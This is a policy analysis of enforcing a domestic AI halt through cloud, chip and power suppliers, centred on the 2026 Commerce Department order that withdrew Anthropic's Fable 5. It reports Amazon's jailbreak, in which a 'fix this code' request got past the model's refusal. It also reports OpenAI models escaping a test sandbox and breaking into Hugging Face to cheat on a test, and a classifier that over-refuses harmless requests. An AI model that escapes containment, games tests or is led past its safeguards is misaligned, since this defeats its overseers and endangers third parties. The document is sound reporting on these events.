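# Enforcing a domestic AI halt through cloud providers, chip suppliers and power utilities in the United States and China

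## What a halt must stop, and who controls the computers

In a domestic AI halt, a government stops AI development, AI use or both within its own borders. The halt would mainly concern the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. In the United States these are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now contains xAI); in China they include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A government can send a lab a direct order, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, or it can give orders to an intermediary, meaning a firm that supplies the lab with cloud computing, chips or electricity.

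The second route is appealing because whoever runs the building can turn the machines off, even if the lab's managers object. Governments already use private firms to enforce rules on customers in other industries. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to airlines, which must check identities and refuse some passengers, and to banks, which must keep records and block illicit transfers. They argue that companies renting out computing could help enforce AI rules in a similar way, up to restricting customers that break them. They meant this as a supplement to regulating the labs. Using the same firms to shut a lab down is a larger step, and whether it can work depends on what has to stop and whose computers the lab uses.

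### What an order could forbid

To train a model, computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both need accelerators, chips specialized for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, but training needs far more of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

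That ratio makes a training halt the easier kind to enforce, since few sites are large enough to matter, but the rule is hard to draft. Most proposals would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Most of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A ceiling on single runs could leave much of that experimental work legal, and those experiments produce better methods. Barnett collects estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, a run under a fixed ceiling could after two years match one that would have needed nine times the ceiling at the start.

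An inference halt has to cover every copy of the model. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model once it exists may be prohibitively difficult, though his conclusion partly concerns rival states that must prove to one another that they have deleted it. A government can search its own companies' premises and question their staff, so containment is easier domestically, at least for a model whose weights have never left the lab's rented machines. An order to the lab would achieve very little if the model were already on thousands of private drives.

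Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the power to restrict it as separate from the power to restrict training or inference. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favors a halt. Post-training is hard to police because much of it now consists of having the model produce answers and then adjusting it according to how good they were, which can look partly like inference from outside. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably tell large training jobs from inference, and measure their size, using billing records and basic technical data that they already hold. Learning finer details, such as what data a run uses, would require access to the customer's code. They list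 deliberate disguise of workloads as an unsolved problem, which proposals for monitoring systems try to address.

A ban on release is narrower, because it stops a lab from publishing a model's weights or selling access to it but lets training and internal use continue. The order would naturally go to the lab. For Anthropic's models, it would also have to go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because each sells access to them through its own service.

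A government could also order chipmakers, builders and utilities to stop adding computing capacity, while leaving existing machines running. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide version, a moratorium on making new AI chips, and cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A freeze would not reduce the computing labs already have, but by the third year they would have far less than if growth had continued.

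Cutting off a lab's whole cloud account makes none of these distinctions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly equally between research and inference, so a complete suspension aimed at its training would also shut down a service with around a billion users.

### The suppliers behind one training run

Amazon built its campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and the site illustrates how many firms a training run depends on. Epoch AI ranks it second among the world's known AI data centers, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and puts it at 1,037 megawatts, which is roughly the demand of 800,000 American homes.

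A run there needs accelerators first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal in computing power to about 470,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard for comparison. An order to stop chip deliveries would not affect the chips already there, but it would delay the next cluster.

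Amazon provides the cooling, networks and staff for the buildings that house the chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Rainier spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi and that most of its chips were doing inference. An order confined to one address, or issued by one state, would therefore stop only part of Rainier, and would stop customers' work there along with any training.

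Anthropic's access to all this depends on a contract. Suspending that contract is probably the quickest way to cut Anthropic off, because Amazon's engineers can revoke a customer's access without touching the hardware. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon, $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. According to Sean, Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver. A supplier that obeyed an order to stop delivering would presumably go unpaid, which gives Amazon a reason to resist.

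Anthropic could try to move the work elsewhere. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software the company built to assign jobs among providers and four families of chips, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. But Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had less computing power than its customers wanted, according to the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. If one large supplier dropped out, Anthropic would have to displace existing work at the others to make room.

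Finally the run needs electricity, either through a utility's grid connection or, at some sites that Anthropic plans, from gas-fired generators on the premises.

### Who owns the machines

Among the American labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their computing capacity. In 2026, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specializes in renting out AI chips, and it is adding more providers. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports a six-year agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD chips. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describes a 20-year lease on an Ohio site that SB Energy will own and operate, with the first computers due in 2028.

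Google's and Meta's labs typically get their computing from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI, and share those computers with other work such as advertising. SpaceX earns more than half its revenue by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

There is less evidence on China, and it is older. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese chip buyers into a single category. In 2024 Heim and colleagues counted Alibaba and ByteDance among the hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud companies that also includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. DeepSeek's 2024 papers describe a cluster that it and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built for themselves. It is harder to establish how far DeepSeek still relies on its own machines in late 2026.

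| Lab | Who owns and operates its computers | Rents or owns | Separate cloud company to command? | Computing in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave; partners at newer dedicated sites | Rents | Yes, several | 1.19 million | Epoch AI; Forlini |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; TensorWave and SB Energy under newer contracts | Rents | Yes, several | 1.74 million | Epoch AI; Dina; Deutscher |
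| Google | Google, plus some capacity from SpaceX | Mostly owns; is a cloud provider | No, except for the rented part | 1.58 million | Epoch AI; Udinmwen |
| Meta | Meta | Mostly owns | For the most part, no | 1.00 million | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | SpaceX | Owns; rents capacity out | No | 0.62 million | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba | Alibaba | Owns; is a cloud provider | No | No separate estimate | Heim and colleagues, 2024 |
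| ByteDance | ByteDance | Owns; is a cloud provider | No | No separate estimate | Heim and colleagues, 2024 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, as of 2024 | Owned its main cluster in 2024 | Uncertain | No separate estimate | DeepSeek's papers, 2024 |

The figures for computing in use are middle estimates with wide margins. Google's lab could have had anything from about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

An order to suspend a customer works against Anthropic and OpenAI because their cloud providers are separate companies. It makes little sense against Google, whose cloud business and AI lab answer to the same board. Heim and colleagues therefore argued that any duty on cloud companies must also cover the computing they supply to themselves. Without such a clause, a halt enforced only through cloud providers would stop Anthropic and OpenAI while Google, Meta and SpaceX kept training. It would also give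 rivals control over the shutdown. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, hold stakes in it and buy its models. To put outside pressure on Google, Meta or SpaceX, a government would mostly have to act through the firms that make their chips or deliver their power.

Meanwhile, AI companies that rent computers are spreading their computing across more suppliers. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. The first of these opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of that year with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet begun by June 30. At such a site, one firm may own the chips, another the building and a third the generators. A government would then have more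 firms to which it could send an order, but none would be as obvious a choice as Amazon is at New Carlisle.

Ownership of AI computing is concentrated for now. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so orders to five companies could cover most of it. But most AI computing probably serves someone other than the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Closing whole data centers would seriously disrupt those other users, while suspending only named customers would leave many machines running that a lab might try to rent under another arrangement.

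Some cut-offs would not need an order. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic by giving 90 days' notice, which it can first do in January 2027. A government could ask SpaceX to use that right, but it would need legal authority to compel a company that refused.

### The power to command a private company

An American president needs legal authority to order a private firm to stop. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War the steelworkers' union called a strike, and President Truman, fearing for the supply of arms, ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief instead of on a statute. The Court ruled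 against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed in a separate opinion that later courts have leaned on more than on Black's. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
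2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on circumstances.
3. When the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had already laid down other procedures for taking over property.

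A presidential order to halt AI without a statute behind it would fall, at best, in what Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* called the "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain. Government lawyers therefore have to find an existing law, such as one on exports, emergencies or defense production, and argue that it authorizes the halt. The law they choose affects which firms can receive the order and whether it can forbid an activity or only a transaction. They would have to find such a law even if the order went to suppliers, because Amazon and electric utilities are also private companies, and *Youngstown* protects them just as it protects Anthropic.

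In China, the Legislation Law forbids ministries to make rules that add to a company's duties without support in a statute or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, the country's cabinet. The executive can therefore, for many purposes, supply the authority that an American president must get from Congress. A company may sue over a decision aimed at it, but the Administrative Litigation Law keeps courts from hearing suits against regulations and orders of general application, and the Communist Party's control over the courts makes a ruling against a national priority improbable. Officials also often use window guidance, unpublished instructions given orally or in private notices, which leaves a company with little to challenge. The state also owns the main grid companies.

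### Five measures

Five measures allow a comparison between orders as different as a letter to a lab and a power cut:

1. Time to issue: how long officials need to produce a valid order once they have decided to act. A letter to one company may take days, a regulation with public comment many months.
2. Time to comply: how long the activity continues after the order arrives. A cloud company can suspend an account almost at once, while a lab may not feel a missed chip delivery until its next cluster is late.
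3. What stops: release, inference, training, post-training or growth in computing, and at which companies.
4. What escapes: work that moves to another provider or another country, chips that officials cannot locate, copies of the weights.
5. Whether the order survives in court, and whether it stays in force while judges consider it.

When Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on April 8, 1952, hours before the strike deadline, the companies submitted at once, under protest. A district judge ruled against the government at the end of April, but an appeals court let the seizure continue, and the owners got their mills back only after the Supreme Court also ruled against the government on June 2, 55 days after the order. An unlawful AI halt might last as long, which could be enough to interrupt a training run, or a judge might suspend it in the first week. In China, legal challenges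 seldom get that far, so it is more useful to ask whether companies obeyed and how soon officials relented.

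## A direct order to a lab: the Commerce Department and Anthropic, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide within five hours. The US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Because *Youngstown* requires the executive to find a statute for such an order, Commerce relied on export control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad. Using that law allowed Commerce to act very quickly but limited what the order could cover.

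### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Before the launch, Anthropic, outside testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

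Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers and investors, ran its own tests. CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the method. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, planted some new ones, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model also wrote a program showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent is known as a jailbreak.

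On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources recall him adding that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

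Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, they called again at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not. The legal order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's complaint. Anthropic complied in under five hours, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Officials had wanted much the same thing at 1 p.m., but only the letter carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties.

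Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its own services and from those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell Anthropic's models. Lutnick therefore did not need to write to the cloud companies.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version over the following weekend. He said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* adds that the White House first had the National Security Agency check Amazon's finding, which the agency confirmed.

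Anthropic agreed that the bypass existed but thought it trivial. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and the flaws were minor and already known. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

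Withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody if attackers could get everything the jailbreak gave them from GPT-5.5. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because none reached the level of Mythos. That would justify singling out Anthropic if the jailbreak had exposed the abilities that set Mythos apart, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Officials may also have had reasons that predated Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government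 asked. Relations were already bad because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.

The two sides also disagree about whether the government had cleared the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval, and that an official complained the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both could be true, since Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect.

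### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter.

An "is informed" letter avoids that delay. The Bureau privately tells a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect at once. The Bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that those letters concerned particular buyers and often preceded public restrictions. Anthropic's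 letter covered every foreign national worldwide, and Just Security finds no precedent for that breadth.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the Bureau require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transfers that now needed a license: sending either model out of the United States, sending it between foreign countries, transferring it within one, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until the Bureau revised or withdrew it by another letter.

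Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is called a deemed export. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the regulations treat it as an export to India. The rule protects secrets that people could carry abroad in their memory, and companies can follow it because they know whom they employ.

Anthropic did not know the nationality of its users, who by its own account numbered in the hundreds of millions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, notes that people can sign up for AI services with little more than an email address and hide their location with a cheap virtual private network. Blocking foreign internet addresses would also have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Because any mistake carried penalties and there was no grace period, Anthropic could comply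 only by switching the models off for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended a full shutdown all along and used a rule about foreigners because it had no rule for Americans. The sequence of events supports this. Officials had already demanded on a 1 p.m. call that Anthropic take the models down, and no published account of the call mentions nationality. The letter that followed had the same result only because Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship and location. A lab that verified both could have kept serving Americans in the United States.

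### Whether using a model exports anything

The legal theory is strongest for the model's weights, which are technology that someone could copy and carry abroad. But the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used Fable 5. As Rozenshtein notes, a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any of its customers.

For the order to reach customers, Commerce needed remote use of the model to count as an export, but the Bureau's past positions make that hard to argue. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau said that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights or code.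 The Bureau had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers gradually reveal the model. In distillation, a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. In response, the essay points to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, from which an engineer can partly reconstruct the source. The regulations nevertheless leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation would make sharing a model's answers one.

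Rozenshtein also suggests that Commerce could control the model's answers instead of the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If equipment for cyberattacks is a controlled item, an answer explaining how to build it may be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases its answers to whoever asked. This approach avoids the difficulty over "release", but it would cover only dangerous answers. Lutnick required a license for the models as a whole, without naming any class of answer or any controlled item the answers would help someone make. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers, which returns the argument to the disputed jailbreak.

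The provisions Lutnick cited also have problems. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet the order covered Canadians and Germans. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews, Lutnick justified this by the risk that someone would divert the models to China, Russia or other countries of concern. That risk can explain some of the order's breadth, since a buyer in one country may pass goods to another, but it is a weak reason for barring Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

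Lawyers who looked at the letter in its first days disagreed about its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's best case, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a cautious official stops the export first and settles the technical merits afterwards. This argument may justify acting quickly, but it assumes that an export was taking place.

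Congress has shown some doubt on that point. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. In *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), published by his office, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that export controls as written do not apply to remote access. A court need not accept Lawler's view of existing law, but 369 House members voted to add this power, and five months later Commerce acted as though it already had it.

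The Act is not law. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new version went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still a bill on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. If enacted, it would repair much of the legal theory behind the Anthropic letter, but only for foreign users, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access "by a foreign person".

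### The review that did not happen, and the lawsuit

Four House members, two from each party, questioned the procedure within a week. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process of interagency review and public notice that § 4817(b)(2) sets out for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, what entitled him to skip it.

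S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the Bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the Bureau had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export license applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. Kessler's answer describes how the Bureau handles such letters, but it does not settle the members' question of whether § 4817 imposes its own process when Commerce uses it to declare something an emerging technology.

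Kessler also said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's phone call. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does that kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested both the original and improved safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

In Kessler's reading, Commerce can block a model without consulting anyone, but three other departments would ordinarily review an application for a license to release it again. Anthropic avoided the licensing process by negotiating directly with the administration until Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

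The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

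Such a suit is harder to win than an ordinary challenge to a federal agency. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The controls had lasted 18 days, and no judge had ruled on them. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted three times as long and produced a precedent against him. Commerce withdrew its order before a court could set such a precedent, so it can still use the same legal theory in another letter.

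### What the order left alone

| Activity | License needed after June 12? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the two models by people abroad | Yes, whatever their nationality | Stopped |
| Use by foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's staff | Yes | Stopped; Lutnick exempted the staff for Mythos 5 on June 26 |
| Use by US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | No | Stopped, because Anthropic could not identify them |
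| Use of Anthropic's other models | No | Continued |
| Training new models | No | Not covered |

The order therefore halted inference on two models. Its legal scope was narrower, because an American in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to offer it. The R Street Institute observes that nothing in the directive would have stopped that American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

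The order did not cover training, and an export license requirement would probably fail to stop a training run that stayed inside the country. Suppose the government wanted Anthropic to stop a run at New Carlisle, Indiana. The weights stay on the chips there, and nobody outside the company uses the unfinished model. If only Americans work on the run, there is no export of any kind, so the license requirement would not apply. Even under the broad theory that a model's answers are controlled technology, there is an export only if a foreigner receives them.

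Commerce could also slow a training run by restricting a lab's foreign staff. Model weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, so a letter could require a license before any foreign national at the lab handled the new model's weights. Frontier labs depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and Rozenshtein warns that such a rule would make it very difficult to recruit them. The run might slow badly while the lab reassigned people. But the earlier rule about foreigners accidentally became a shutdown for everyone because the lab did not know its users' citizenship. A lab does know the citizenship of its employees, so it could keep the run going with Americans.

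Export controls could do more to stop a lab from evading a halt. If Congress or a court had stopped training in the United States and the company tried to copy the weights to a data center abroad, the transfer would clearly be an export, and the Commerce Department could forbid it the same day with an "is informed" letter.

Export law is poorly suited to the kind of danger involved in an incident at OpenAI in July. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to do it. The danger arose inside the lab, from a model that had no foreign user, so requiring a license for foreign access would not have made the test safer.

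### After the letter

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14 and met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and access returned on July 1.

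By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models before release, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. In the June 30 letter, as quoted by Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He gave no criteria for deciding whether either had happened. The possibility of renewed controls gives the commitments more force than ordinary voluntary promises, even though no regulation contains them.

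The order also influenced OpenAI, which had not received it. After a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the Anthropic letter had predicted this effect to Axios, calling the letter "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

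Officially there is no such regime. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for labs to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had until August 1 to work out the details but published nothing by then. On September 9 a coalition was still asking the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

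On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on December 3, they and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

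None of these four goals requires a lab to stop. An auditor may conclude that a model is dangerous, but the accord is nonbinding and carries no penalty, even for failing to hire an auditor. An audit that found a model dangerous could still matter if it gave Commerce the kind of technical findings that were missing in June. The White House has also considered turning the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

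Congress has not created a power to block a model. The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, before the Anthropic letter. According to Spencer Fane's summary, its main provisions would require large developers to report on their models and submit to independent verification, protect whistleblowers, and suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. On August 3, five senators asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use against dangerous models and how a company could contest a restriction.

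At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what the government could do if the next lab declined to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

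## Pressure through government contractors: the Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic itself. Earlier, on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had tried to isolate the company by ordering the military's contractors to stop dealing with it. Those contractors include the firms that own most of the computers Anthropic uses, so this is the closest the United States has come to cutting a frontier lab off from its suppliers. Hegseth wanted the military to use Claude with fewer restrictions and was not trying to halt AI.

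The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute escalated. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

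The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X.

### Whom the directive covered

Hegseth wrote that, effective immediately, "no contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States ..." could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this applied to any company that had the military as a customer, whatever its business with Anthropic.

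Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022, and the first three also supply Anthropic. Amazon runs the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, which is plainly a commercial activity, so it would have had to cut Anthropic off or give up its military business. Nvidia would probably have faced the same choice, since the military buys computers containing its chips and "supplier" is a vague term. Barring Nvidia from doing business with Anthropic would have stopped direct sales, but perhaps not sales to a cloud company that rented the chips to Anthropic. By late 2026, the same wording would also cover SpaceX, which launches military satellites and rents computing to Anthropic.

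Hegseth very likely had not thought this through, because the same post required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so if those partners had dropped Anthropic that evening, the company could not have kept providing the service.

### Two laws about what the government buys

Hegseth's post cited no statute. On March 4, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Jones Walker, officials had signed two letters on the same day, each citing a different law. Both laws address the risk of someone tampering with technology the government buys, for instance by hiding malicious code in it.

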